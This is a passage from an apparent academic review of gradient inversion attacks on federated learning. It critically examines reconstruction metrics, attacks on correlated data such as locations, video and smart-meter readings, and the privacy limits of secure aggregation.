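Wei and colleagues' description of the attack suggests two other explanations. First, their algorithm chooses one label, the class with the largest gradient. That label is right for every record in a single-class batch but for only one record in a batch of 16 different classes. Second, they define the attack on a user's combined update as a search for one of the private records, which the attacker repeats from different starting images to find more.

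A search of this kind should work better when the records are alike. A single dummy image can nearly reproduce the gradient of 16 similar images with the same label, but cannot easily do so for 16 unrelated images. Guo and colleagues' cosine of 0.95 is evidence for this, even though their pictures were unrelated. When the records are similar, an attacker can easily find one image that resembles them all but has difficulty telling them apart. Whether finding that image counts as reconstructing "the entire batch" depends on how the reconstruction is scored.

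Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide more systematic evidence in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*. Their attack, FedLeak, changes gradient matching in two main ways. It compares only the largest half of the gradient's entries, and it shortens a step when the slope just ahead points the other way. The server is passive and has no information about the users' data distributions. They tested FedLeak on five classes of microscope images of lung and colon tissue, using batches of 32 and a pretrained ResNet10.

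| Classes held by each user | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 18.82 | 18.38 | 17.97 | 17.85 | 17.73 |

Here the attack does slightly better with fewer classes, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found. But the two experiments have different starting points. This one starts with five classes, so a batch of 32 holds about six images per class, and nearly every image already shares its label with several others. Going down to one class raises that group size from about six to 32. If the attack always returned the average of the images that share a label, this change would lower reconstruction quality by only about 0.6 decibels, because an average of six images is already almost as poor a match for each original as an average of 32. A modest gain from some other source could easily outweigh that loss.

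Easier label recovery could produce such a gain. FedLeak infers the labels before it reconstructs the images, and a single label should be easier to infer than a mixture of five. In a separate test on ImageNet, also with batches of 32, leaving out label inference lowered PSNR by 1.13 decibels, from 19.07 to 17.94. This is about the same as the 1.09-decibel difference between one-class and five-class users. Fan and colleagues do not report label accuracy for the skewed users, so we can't tell how much of that difference comes from easier label recovery.

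The scoring could also explain the gain. For each original image, Fan and colleagues find the most similar reconstruction in the batch and calculate the score from that pair, so one reconstruction can count towards several originals. When all of a user's images share a class, each original has 32 candidate reconstructions of the right tissue type, instead of about six. The higher score corresponds to a squared error about 22% lower. If the attack mostly returned blends, and images of one tissue type varied 22% less than images of all five, the score would rise by this much without the attacker recovering any more detail.

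Another comparison in the same paper supports this explanation. Fan and colleagues also varied the skew with a Dirichlet distribution, and tested both FedLeak and ROGS, an older attack that uses a generative model. As alpha fell from 5 to 0.1, making the data more skewed, FedLeak's score rose by 0.46 decibels, from 17.60 to 18.06, and ROGS's rose by 0.55, from 10.38 to 10.93. Yet ROGS's reconstructions were very poor. In a harder test with several local steps, volunteers judged that only 0.35% of ROGS's images strongly resembled the originals, compared with 20.4% of FedLeak's. ROGS gained at least as much from skew as FedLeak despite recovering almost nothing, which is easier to explain by the images or the scoring than by better separation.

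The complexity of the images made a larger difference than the number of classes. Fan and colleagues sorted the tissue images into five groups by total variation, and FedLeak scored 19.64 on the smoothest group and 16.07 on the most detailed. Some of the apparent effect of class skew could therefore come from which classes the attacked users held. Fan and colleagues concluded that heterogeneity had little effect on the attack and used evenly distributed data for their other experiments.

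FedLeak's absolute scores also depend heavily on the set-up. *Cracking Federated Privacy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) compared FedLeak with the paper's own attack on a randomly initialised ResNet-18. FedLeak scored 14.05 decibels on single CIFAR-10 images, whereas Fan and colleagues had reported 23.06 for batches of 16. The networks, starting weights and software differed, so the lower score doesn't refute the earlier one. But it suggests that a one-decibel difference between skewed and balanced users might not carry over to another system.

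The new attack in *Cracking Federated Privacy* first matches the gradient's direction and then its size. It greatly improved the reconstruction of single images, but was only about as good as the best earlier attack for batches of 16 or more. The experiments do not show how it handles users with skewed data, because each simulated user draws a random batch from a test set. The researchers could have tested this with one of their datasets, CelebA-HQ, by comparing a batch of photos of one person with a batch of photos of many people. The dataset labels faces by identity, and they kept only people with at least 15 photos.

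### When resemblance counts as recovery

A blurred average of similar photos can score surprisingly well on PSNR. Suppose a batch holds twenty portraits of one child, and each pixel varies across them with a standard deviation of 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their average would score about 22 decibels against each portrait, as good as Guo and colleagues' best result. For twenty unrelated photos with a standard deviation of 0.25, the average would score about 12 decibels.

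Fan and colleagues class a PSNR of 20 or more as a "very high" risk, at which an attacker can recover the meaning of nearly all the user's data. The average portrait would fall into this class. That rating would be fair if the user wants to hide the child's identity, but wrong if the secret is a detail in one photo, such as a bruise or the name of a school, because averaging would blur it out.

Geng and colleagues pair images more strictly, matching each reconstruction to a different original and choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity. This prevents one good reconstruction from counting twice. But an attack that returned twenty copies of the average portrait would still score 22 decibels on every pair.

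A researcher could also compare each reconstruction with the other photos in the batch. If the reconstruction scores 26 decibels against its own photo and 22 against the next most similar one, it contains detail specific to its own photo, whereas a score of 22 against both means it contains only what the photos share. Comparing it with photos of the same child taken on a different day would show how much of the shared content is the face and how much is the room.

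Experiments should also count exposed people separately from recovered photos. If an attacker reconstructs one recognisable face from twenty portraits of the same person, the attack exposes one person. Counting that as twenty successes would greatly overstate the attack's power, while counting it as zero because no photo is exact would miss the exposure. Fan and colleagues' volunteers judged whether two images had a strong overlap in meaning, which is closer to testing whether a person was exposed. Their answers can't show whether the attacker recovered a particular photo.

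The starting image can distort the score in a similar way. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) start their search from an image of the right general kind, such as a chest X-ray. This speeds up the search, but because all chest X-rays look somewhat alike, the starting image already resembles each private one before the attacker uses the gradient. Only the improvement over the starting image's score is evidence of leakage from the user's update.

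### Batch-normalisation statistics from an unusual user

Some attacks use the means and variances in a network's batch-normalisation layers as an additional clue. They penalise dummy images whose internal signals have different statistics from those the attacker expects. Hatamizadeh and colleagues measure this with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BN}} = \sum_l \lVert \mu_l(\hat x)-\bar\mu_l\rVert_2 + \sum_l \lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat x)-\bar\sigma_l^2\rVert_2,$$

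where $\mu_l(\hat x)$ and $\sigma_l^2(\hat x)$ are the means and variances that the dummy images produce in layer $l$, and $\bar\mu_l$ and $\bar\sigma_l^2$ are the running averages stored in the model. The clue helps if the user's batch is typical of the data behind those averages. A skewed user's batch may not be.

The network updates its running average after each batch by keeping 90% of the old value and adding 10% of the new one. Suppose a certain signal averages 0.5 over all users, but 0.9 over one user's portraits of a child. After one batch, the user's running average is

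$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.54.$$

An attacker who looks for images with an average of 0.54 will tend towards pictures typical of the whole population. The penalty would be larger for the true portraits than for an unrelated set of ordinary photos. The old average fades slowly and still makes up nearly half of the total after seven batches.

An attacker who knows both running averages can avoid this mistake by calculating the batch's own value, $(0.54 - 0.45)/0.1 = 0.9$. This calculation underlies Valadi and colleagues' finding that a server can obtain exact statistics if users share their running averages. The value helps the attacker because it describes what this user's photos have in common. After several batches, the equation gives only a weighted sum of the batches' averages, but even this sum could be informative if every batch shows the same child.

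The variances can also mislead an attacker. In a convolutional network, a signal's variance combines differences between places in the same image with differences between images, and near-duplicates barely differ from one another. An attacker who expects the population's variance may therefore produce images with too much contrast, or invent differences between frames that were nearly identical.

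Hatamizadeh and colleagues studied a related problem, in which the statistics change while the user trains. They found that earlier attacks treated the statistics as fixed, so small errors built up over several batches and made the attacks impractical. Their attack tracks the updates and succeeded against users they call "high-risk", but it too became less accurate with more local steps. They did not set out to measure class skew, so the figures above illustrate how the clue can fail but do not estimate how often it does.

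### Images from a generative model

A generative model trained on many similar pictures can fill in detail that the gradient doesn't reveal. In the simplest version, the attacker keeps this model fixed and adjusts its input, a short list of numbers that the model turns into an image. The attacker looks for a list whose image has the right label and produces a gradient close to the user's. This involves far fewer values than adjusting every pixel, and the result usually looks like a real photograph.

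A reconstructed image may not match any of the user's images. Guo and colleagues tested the attack Generative Gradient Leakage (GGL) with a generator trained on ImageNet. When they replaced the user's gradient with random noise but kept the labels, the attack still produced convincing images of the right classes, so the labels and the generator accounted for much of what made the images convincing. They also applied the same generator to CIFAR-100, whose images come from a different distribution, and the results did not show the right kind of object.

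For that reason, Guo and colleagues found that GGL's output did not get worse under the conditions that harm ordinary gradient matching, including repeated labels. If a batch holds twenty photos labelled "child", the attacker could obtain sharp pictures of twenty plausible children. These would disclose the label and perhaps the count, which the attacker needed to know before starting, but not what this user's child looks like.

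Other generative attacks depend more on the gradient. One adjusts the generator's weights, and another trains a network on outside data to turn gradients directly into images. Guo and colleagues found that both can recover the original pixels, but repeated labels make them less accurate. The first worked only on networks with sigmoid activations, which are now rare in image models, and the second needed data resembling the user's.

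Guo and colleagues point out that PSNR is a poor way to judge images from a fixed generator. In Fan and colleagues' tests on skin-lesion images in batches of 16, GGL scored 11.76 and FedLeak scored 23.35. The low score shows that GGL did not reproduce the pixels, but GGL may still have captured something medically important, such as the shape of a lesion. A perceptual score has the opposite weakness, because any realistic lesion might look close to the original.

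Replacing the gradient with noise is a useful control for attacks on similar images. A stricter control would replace it with the gradient of another user whose batch has the same labels. Suppose the first user's photos show their child. If the reconstructions resemble the child just as much after the swap, the resemblance came from the generator. If the resemblance disappears, the first user's gradient leaked information about the child's face, even if the result can't be matched to any single photo.

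## Naturally correlated data: video, time series and location traces

Similarity between a user's records hinders the Cocktail Party Attack, but other attacks exploit it. If a phone records its position every ten minutes, each position is usually near the previous one, so an attacker who has recovered one position knows roughly where to look for the next.

### Adding expectations to the search

Most of these attacks extend gradient matching by penalizing dummy data that differ from what the attacker expects, as total variation does for photographs. For correlated data, the penalty might apply to a sudden jump in position, or to an evening's electricity use that differs greatly from the previous evening's. By contrast, the Cocktail Party Attack's independence penalty grows as the outputs become more alike.

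Suppose gradient matching alone locates a phone with a typical error of 500 metres, and predicting its position from the previous one gives a typical error of 300 metres. If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, the best combination of both has an error of about 257 metres. If the gradient's error rises to 3,000 metres, the combined error is still about 299 metres, but nearly all of the accuracy comes from the prediction. An accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the latest gradient leaked much.

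Sometimes different records produce the same gradient, so an attacker can't tell from the gradient alone which record was used. He and Anle (2025), in *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, attacked programs that learn by trial and error. Each record holds a state, the program's action, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The reward and next state affect the gradient only through one number, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, where $Q$ estimates future reward and $\gamma$ discounts it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 and an estimated future reward of 10 give the same number as a reward of 0.1 and an estimated future reward of 11.

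To choose between such answers, He and Anle train a second model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and penalise dummy data that differ from its prediction. Most of the detail in the recovered next state must come from this model, because the gradient supplies only that one number about it. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the mean squared error of the recovered states rose from about 0.000001 for one record to 0.0003 for a batch of ten. For the video game Pong, whose states are images, the attack often recovered only noise from batches of more than three. The penalty links the two states within each record but not different records in the batch.

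### Locations that blend into an average

*Location Leakage in Federated Signal Maps* (Bakopoulou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied a model that predicts mobile signal strength from a phone's position. A passive server used gradient matching to search for a single location that would explain each update. The location it found was close to the average of all the locations in the batch.

When the network starts with a fully connected layer, the search finds the same weighted average that a server gets by dividing a unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient. Bakopoulou and colleagues show that its distance from the plain average $\bar x$ is

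$$\frac{1}{B\,|\bar g|}\,\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} (g_i-\bar g)(x_i-\bar x)\Big\|.$$

Here $g_i$ is record $i$'s error signal at that unit. If the phone never moved, every $x_i - \bar x$ is zero and the attacker recovers its position exactly. The attacker's error can grow as the locations spread out, and as the model learns and the average error signal $\bar g$ shrinks.

An average location is informative only if the user was mostly in one place. If a phone takes 90 readings at home and ten at a shop a kilometre away, the average lies 100 metres from home. If it takes half its readings at home and half at an office two kilometres away, the average lies midway between them, perhaps somewhere the user has never been.

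The main test used the phone of one person who lived and worked on a university campus. Bakopoulou and colleagues scored the attack by the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the recovered points would have to move to match the true distribution. The distance was 5.3 when each batch covered an hour, 7.6 when each covered a week, and 21.3 for points placed on the campus at random. The weekly batches held 3,492 readings on average, yet the recovered points still revealed the person's home and workplace.

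Another of their experiments is close to a controlled test of correlation. They had the phone train on only about 16 readings a week, chosen either at random or by taking one from each cluster of nearby readings. Random selection kept the original concentration around a few places, and the distance was 7.6. Taking one reading per cluster spread the readings out and roughly doubled the distance, to 15.2. But it also moved the average, because a café visited once then counts as much as the user's home. The distance may therefore have increased partly because the attacker correctly found a misleading average.

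Differences between users had a separate effect, through the shared model. In simulations with London data, the attack on one user did better when the other participant moved around different places (a distance of 23.0) than when their movements were similar (26.2 to 29.3). Bakopoulou and colleagues explain that dissimilar data slow training, so gradients stay large and informative for longer. The evidence is weak, because more than 90% of the attacks in these runs ended outside the study area and were left out of the score.

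### Starting from the previous location

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, attacked models that predict where a person will go next. Their attack, ST-GIA, makes three changes to gradient matching:

- It starts each search from the location it recovered in the previous round.
- Whenever the search leaves the road network, it moves the dummy location to the nearest point on a road.
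- It averages the results when it has recovered the same location in several rounds.

The experiments simulated 100 users from each dataset, with positions about ten minutes apart, and counted a recovery as successful if the recovered location was within 500 metres of the true one. The table gives success rates in percent for New York bus data (NYCB) and for check-ins from Gowalla, a social network. "Plain" is the original gradient matching of Zhu, Liu and Han.

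| Training round | NYCB, plain | NYCB, ST-GIA | Gowalla, plain | Gowalla, ST-GIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1 | 89.5 | 28.1 | 56.2 |
| 10 | 68.7 | 82.5 | 25.2 | 53.1 |
| 30 | 46.4 | 70.9 | 17.3 | 25.0 |
| 50 | 26.9 | 42.5 | 15.3 | 18.7 |

On Gowalla, ST-GIA's advantage was largest in the first round, at 28 percentage points, and had almost disappeared by round 50. In the first round, ST-GIA has no previous location to start from and only one recovery to average, so its advantage there probably comes from the road map, which provides knowledge about the city and doesn't depend on correlation between one person's records.

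Zheng and colleagues also tested the starting point separately and found that using the previous location raised the success rate by at least 20%. By contrast, in a test on one weekly batch, Bakopoulou and colleagues reached nearly the same answer from 20 different starting points. The results probably differ because Bakopoulou and colleagues allowed up to 400,000 steps per search, whereas ST-GIA's tests allowed 200. A nearby start saves an attacker many steps, but it may not change the result of a long search.

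Averaging helps if the errors in different rounds are unrelated. Nine recoveries with independent errors of 300 metres would average to an error of about 100 metres, but if all nine land on the same wrong street, the average will too. *AGIC* (2022) describes a stricter way to combine rounds. When the attacker works out that one record appeared in several batches, the search uses a single dummy copy of it, which has to fit the gradients from all those batches. This suits a record that really recurs, but if the attacker mistook two consecutive video frames for the same record, the method would reconstruct them as identical.

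### Letting a language model guess the next stop

ST-GIA weakens as training goes on because the gradients contain less and less information. *Extracting Spatiotemporal Data from Gradients with Large Language Models* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ST-GIA+, which tries to compensate by having GPT-3.5 propose five places the person might go next, based on the locations recovered so far. The attack then runs gradient matching and moves the result to the nearest of the five. It also discards outlying recoveries before averaging the rest.

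This made no difference in the first round, when the language model had no history to use. At round 50, the average error on the bus data was 959 metres with ST-GIA+, compared with 1,563 metres with ST-GIA. On Gowalla, it was 1,247 metres, compared with 1,693. The gradients reveal least in these late rounds, so much of the improvement may come from the predictions. Zheng and colleagues do not report how accurate the five guesses are without the new gradient, which would show how much the gradient adds.

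The guesses have to fit the person's movements. Buses follow fixed routes, and a predictor trained on the bus data helped the attack more than the same kind of predictor trained on mobile app data. GPT-4o did no better than GPT-3.5, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to prompts written for GPT-3.5.

The two papers' results are also hard to reconcile. The later one reports an average error of 22 metres for ST-GIA on Gowalla in the first round. If that is right, at most 4.4% of the errors can exceed 500 metres, even if all the others are zero, so the success rate should be at least 95.6%. The earlier paper reports 56.2%. The experiments must have differed in set-up or in how they treated failures. Neither paper states the batch size, so it is unclear whether the attack recovered single positions or averages like those on the campus.

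### Daily cycles in electricity use

*TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attacks forecasting models, such as one that predicts tomorrow's electricity use from today's. Each record has a history and a target, and the attacker tries to recover both. A household's readings can show when people get up, go out and go on holiday.

The attack first trains a network on auxiliary data, here a held-out part of the same dataset. The network learns to turn a gradient into likely ranges for the readings at each time of day. The attack then searches for readings that match the gradient, with penalties for leaving those ranges, for departing from a straight-line trend and for breaking a regular cycle. For readings $s_1,\dots,s_T$ and a cycle of $p$ steps, the last penalty is

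$$\frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{t=1}^{T-p} |s_t - s_{t+p}|.$$

If the data have a daily cycle, this pulls the value at 7 p.m. on the second day towards the value at 7 p.m. on the first. The attack also measures the distance between gradients by summing absolute differences, whereas most earlier attacks use squared differences or angles.

Meijer and colleagues tested TS-Inverse on three electricity datasets and one air-quality dataset. They scored errors from 0 (perfect) to 2. For example, a true reading of 1.0 recovered as 0.8 scores 0.22. The table compares TS-Inverse with the best of the earlier attacks for a batch of one record and a temporal convolutional network, the hardest of the three main networks to attack.

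| Dataset | History, best earlier attack | History, TS-Inverse | Target, best earlier attack | Target, TS-Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity 370 | 0.158 | 0.097 | 0.362 | 0.007 |
| London smart meters | 0.743 | 0.194 | 1.079 | 0.106 |
| Proprietary electricity data | 0.530 | 0.172 | 1.028 | 0.021 |
| Air quality (KDDCup) | 0.728 | 0.509 | 1.072 | 0.042 |

The paper claims at least a twofold to tenfold improvement. This holds for the targets, but on two of the four datasets the error in the history fell by less than half. On a simple fully connected network, an earlier attack had already recovered both the history and the targets almost perfectly.

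Knowledge of daily cycles seems to add little to the gain for single records. Without the time-series penalties, the attack scored 0.081 on the history in Electricity 370 and 0.208 on the London data, about the same as the full version. The new distance measure probably accounts for most of the improvement.

The penalties matter much more when the gradient mixes several records. The next table gives errors in the history for batches of four, using the penalty strength that worked best on each dataset.

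| Dataset | No penalty | Cycle penalty | Trend penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity 370 | 0.515 | 0.163 | 0.281 |
| London smart meters | 0.603 | 0.467 | 0.495 |
| Proprietary electricity data | 0.956 | 0.372 | 0.475 |

On Electricity 370, adding the learned ranges to both penalties reduced the error to 0.124. These results are averages of only two runs, and a real attacker would have to choose the penalty's strength without seeing the true readings. They are still the clearest evidence here that temporal structure helps an attacker separate the examples in a batch.

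Assuming structure in the data helps an attack only if the data have that structure. Total variation, which penalizes differences between neighboring values, improves reconstructed photographs, but applying it to the history raised one earlier attack's error on Electricity 370 from 0.002 to 0.029, because electricity use can jump sharply when someone turns on an oven.

TS-Inverse could also exploit correlation between records. Its cycle and trend penalties apply within each record, and none of its terms links particular records in a batch. In the electricity data, each record covers two days and the next starts a day later, so the target of one record is the history of the next. If a batch held consecutive records from one household, an attacker could require the reconstructions of the shared days to match.

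### Video frames, one at a time

In *Images in Motion?* (2025), Rasul, Alqobaisi and colleagues applied gradient matching to three surveillance videos from UCF-Crime, a collection of footage of crimes and other unusual events. They shrank each frame from 240 by 320 pixels to 32 by 32, trained LeNet on one frame at a time, and reconstructed each frame from its own gradient. They then enlarged the results to 128 by 128 pixels with super-resolution software, which fills in plausible detail. One program used no real frames, and another copied textures from one or more real frames of the same video.

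The table gives the PSNR and then the SSIM of each version against the original video. SSIM measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical images.

| Camera movement | Before enhancement | No reference frame | One reference | Several references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.47 / 0.197 | 28.86 / 0.231 | 28.76 / 0.221 | 28.76 / 0.221 |
| Little | 28.40 / 0.203 | 28.75 / 0.215 | 28.68 / 0.225 | 28.68 / 0.226 |
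| Frequent | 28.63 / 0.288 | 28.74 / 0.296 | 28.95 / 0.318 | 28.95 / 0.318 |

Enhancement raised PSNR by less than 0.4 decibels, and using more than one reference frame helped very little, perhaps because frames from one video are so similar. Rasul and colleagues report that gradient matching recovered the small frames perfectly. The SSIM scores are low because they compare enlarged versions of those frames with a much sharper original. The network never received the missing detail, so the gradient couldn't leak it. Any detail that enhancement restored came from the software or the reference frames.

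Testing the attack on batches of one frame does not show what happens when an attacker has to separate frames mixed together in one gradient. The attack also recovered the frames without using their similarity, since it introduced the reference frames only afterwards. With a fixed camera, a single reference frame shows most of the scene. Comparing that frame directly with each private frame would show how much the attacker had learned from the gradients, such as who walked into the room.

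Rasul and colleagues also tried a common alternative, in which a pretrained network turns each clip into a table of features and only a small classifier trains on them. Gradient matching failed to recover the features, even after 20,000 steps. In a follow-up on CIFAR-100 images, gradient matching recovered raw images from both a simple classifier and a moderately complex one, but recovered features only from the simple one.

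They conclude that feature extractors make attacks harder, which is fair for the attacks they tried. But their main attack dates from 2019, and its failure doesn't prove that the information is missing from the gradients. If the classifier began with a fully connected layer, a server could recover the features of a single record exactly by dividing weight gradients by bias gradients, though it would still have to turn those features back into video.

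### Routines, exceptions and repeated records of one person

In these experiments, attackers recovered nearly exact records mainly from batches of one, such as a small video frame or a short series of meter readings. Attacks on large batches revealed coarser information. The attack on the campus phone, for example, did not separate a week's 3,492 readings, but it found where the person lived and worked. Similarly, Meijer and colleagues recovered the trend but not the detailed readings when they attacked a forecasting model built entirely from gated recurrent units, which repeatedly overwrite their memory of earlier readings.

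Recovering a household's routine can do as much harm as recovering an exact record. A burglar would care more about when a house is usually empty than about its electricity use at 3.15 p.m. But many households have similar routines, and an attacker with auxiliary data already knows the typical one. The gradient has therefore leaked something about a household only if the recovered routine fits that household better than it fits others.

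Attacks that rely on routines are also likely to miss exceptions. If someone who normally goes from work to the gym visits a cancer clinic instead, the clinic probably won't be among a language model's five guesses, and ST-GIA+ will move the recovered location to one of the usual places. The cycle penalty in TS-Inverse would likewise pull the readings from a night away from home towards those of a normal evening. Attacks that isolate single records, by contrast, recover unusual records first. A server that ran both kinds of attack could learn a person's habits from the first and some of the exceptions from the second.

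The same reasoning should apply to repeated scans of one patient, photos of one child or messages by one author, though none of these experiments used such data. For example, a hospital's server that held a patient's scan from last year could use it as the starting point when reconstructing a new one. The sensitive information might be the change between the two scans, such as three millimetres of tumour growth, so a researcher would have to measure how well the attack recovers that change.

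## Analysis and measurement: what a sum of users' updates reveals

In the attacks described so far, the server examines a single user's update. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server see only the sum of many users' updates. The sum hides most of what is specific to one user, but it can reveal what the users have in common.

### How secure aggregation works

In one common design, phones hide their updates behind random numbers that cancel in the sum. Suppose phones A, B and C want to send 3, 5 and 1. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If A and B pick 40, A and C pick 62, and B and C pick 17, the phones send:

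- A: 3 + 40 + 62 = 105
- B: 5 − 40 + 17 = −18
- C: 1 − 62 − 17 = −78

These add up to 9, the true total, but none of them reveals its phone's original number. Real protocols do this for every entry of an update, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit so that each masked number looks random.

The protection depends on the other users. If the owners of B and C tell the server their numbers, it can subtract 5 and 1 from the total and learn A's. *Multi-Server Secure Aggregation with Arbitrary Collusion and Heterogeneous Security Constraints* (2026) analyses systems in which servers collude with users in this way. "Heterogeneous" in the title refers to users' security requirements, not their data.

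Secure aggregation guarantees that the server can learn nothing about individual updates from the masked updates beyond their sum, as described in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The guarantee does not cover how much the server can learn about one user from the sum itself. Grining and Klonowski (2016), in *Towards Extending Noiseless Privacy*, give the example of income statistics. A country's average income reveals almost nothing about a particular neighbour, but the exact average for a small community might reveal a lot. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) notes that in medical research, secure aggregation hides the messages between institutions but does not limit what the published result reveals about a donor.

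### A bound that shrinks as more users join

Elkordy and colleagues measure leakage by mutual information, which McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, write as a difference between two entropies:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

The entropy $H(X)$ measures uncertainty about $X$, here in bits, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. Suppose two phones each hold a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and the server sees only the total. It starts with one bit of uncertainty about the first phone's value. Half the time the total is 0 or 2, which reveals that value, and the rest of the time the total is 1, which reveals nothing about it. An average of half a bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 0.5 bits. With ten phones, it falls to about 0.08 bits.

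The main theorem of Elkordy and colleagues covers one round of FedSGD. Under one of its two sets of conditions, the information that the sum gives about any one user's update is at most

$$\frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B} + \frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of users, $B$ the batch size, and $d^*$ the number of independent directions in which a gradient varies. The constant $C$ depends on the distribution of the gradients. If updates follow bell curves, the second term alone gives the exact leakage, and the first term allows for departures from that shape. Both terms shrink roughly as $1/N$, so doubling the number of users roughly halves the bound.

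The second term also adds up across directions. In each direction, it is 0.5 bits for two users and 0.015 bits for 50. If gradients vary in 10,000 directions, the total for 50 users is still about 146 bits, far more than the 3.3 bits needed to name one of ten possible diagnoses. The bound adds up across rounds too, so it is 100 times as large for a user who takes part in 100 rounds. Users who drop out or collude with the server don't count towards $N$.

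### Where the proof needs IID data

The proof compares the entropy of the sum of all $N$ updates with the entropy of the sum without the target user. It uses the IID assumption in three ways:

- Because users are independent, the other updates contain no clue to the target's.
- Because all users have the same distribution, both sums have the same covariance once they are rescaled, so it cancels in the comparison.
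- A version of the central limit theorem for IID data then shows that both rescaled sums have nearly the entropy of a bell curve.

Elkordy and colleagues note that a version of the central limit theorem covers independent users with different distributions. They did not use it because the bound would then have "a complex dependency on the moments of the N distributions", which would obscure the roles of $N$ and $B$.

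The bell-curve case shows what changes. If user $i$'s update has variance $v_i$ in some direction and the users are independent, the sum reveals

$$\frac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{v_i}{\sum_{j\neq i} v_j}\right)$$

bits about it. What matters is how much this user's update varies compared with everyone else's combined. The $1/N$ rule holds when all the variances are equal, but a user whose update varies much more than the others' gets less protection.

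A correlated batch can produce such a user. The theorem also assumes that records within a batch are independent, so averaging 20 of them cuts the variance to a twentieth. If the gradients of a user's 20 photos instead have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, averaging barely reduces the variance, leaving it about 18 times as large as it would be with independent photos. If the other 49 users have varied batches, this user leaks 0.23 bits in each direction instead of 0.015. If all 50 users had equally repetitive batches, their variances would be equal and each user would again leak 0.015 bits in each direction.

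The theorem has another limitation, unrelated to differences between users. Elkordy and colleagues justify its assumptions about the shape of the gradients' distribution by citing models of training that require a smooth error function. They acknowledge that this requirement excludes networks with ReLU, which include most of the networks discussed so far.

### Measurements with users whose data differ

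Elkordy and colleagues also estimated the leakage in experiments. They repeated a training round many times, recorded the target user's update and the sum of users' updates each time, and trained a small neural network to estimate the mutual information between the two. With about 20 users whose data were identically distributed, the estimate for FedSGD on CIFAR-10 fell below 5% of the information in a batch of 32 images.

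The same method estimated that one CIFAR-10 image contains 1,403 bits of information, so 5% of a batch, about 2,245 bits, is more than one whole image's worth. For FedAvg, the reported leakage was less than 0.1% of a user's entire dataset of 1,000 images, which is still up to about one image's worth. This doesn't mean that a server could extract an image, since the leaked bits may be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

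The absolute figures are also unreliable. McAllester and Stratos prove that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee a large lower bound on mutual information from a realistic number of samples. With a million samples, a method could guarantee at most about 47 bits. They also found an error in the proof that the estimator used by Elkordy and colleagues is as accurate as claimed. An estimator without guarantees can still be useful, so the decrease in estimated leakage as users are added is more credible than any particular percentage.

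Elkordy and colleagues tested users with different data by dividing CIFAR-10 among them with a Dirichlet distribution, using alpha values of 1, 10, 100 and infinity. They trained a small convolutional network with FedAvg and 2, 5, 10 or 20 users. In a second test, they used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from 3,500 people, and treated each writer as a user. They kept one target writer and drew the others at random to form groups of 2 to 50. In every case, leakage fell as the number of users grew.

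However, most of these users were not very different from one another. Elkordy and colleagues divided the data using Hsu and colleagues' method. At alpha = 1, the most skewed setting they tested, two of a user's records share a class about 55% of the time. This falls to 18% at alpha = 10, and at alpha = 100 each user's classes are almost evenly balanced. The differences between users in FEMNIST are more natural, but we can't tell from the result for one target writer what would happen to someone with very unusual handwriting.

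The way they repeated each round causes a more basic problem. As they describe it, every user keeps the same local dataset in all the repetitions, and under FedAvg the user trains on all of it, so only the order of the records changes. The estimate therefore measures what the sum reveals about the order in which a phone processed its photos, not which photos it held. If every photo shows the same child, the child affects the update in much the same way each time, and mutual information doesn't capture what stays constant. They did redraw the target's data in a separate test of leakage over many rounds, but they report no version of that test with users whose data are skewed.

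They left FedSGD out of the heterogeneity tests, saying "it will not be affected by user heterogeneity", but they don't explain why. The claim is roughly true of training, because the average of the users' gradients is the same as one gradient over all their records, whoever holds them. Under FedAvg, however, the models of users with skewed data drift apart during the local steps.

The claim is wrong with respect to privacy. Suppose 20 hospitals each send one gradient and only one of them treats a certain disease. Applying the label-counting equation to the sum gives the group's count for that disease, which is also that hospital's own count. The claim also conflicts with the paper's remark that its FedSGD bound would change if users had different distributions.

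### When only one user fills part of the sum

Elkordy and colleagues close with an example in which summing fails completely. Three users' updates are zero in the last quarter of their entries, but the fourth user's is not, so the sum in that quarter equals the fourth user's update. If this user could have sent either of two updates that differ there, the server can always tell which one it was, no matter how many more users with zeros in the same places are added.

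With the word-count inputs that McMahan and colleagues warned about, some entries in the sum could come from a single user. If only one person in the group typed "chemotherapy", the entries for that word come entirely from that person. The same is true of the entries for a ReLU unit that only one user's photos activate.

Elkordy and colleagues consider such cases unlikely. They argue that if all users' data come from the same distribution and three users' updates stay within a certain set of directions, the fourth user's update will almost certainly stay within it too. This argument doesn't apply to a user whose data differ from everyone else's, who is much more likely to contribute to entries that the others leave at zero.

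Mutual information is an average, so it can stay low even if an update occasionally exposes all of a user's data. Suppose a user has a one in 10,000 chance of sending an update that exposes a whole 1,403-bit photo, and otherwise leaks nothing. The average leakage is about 0.14 bits.

### What users have in common

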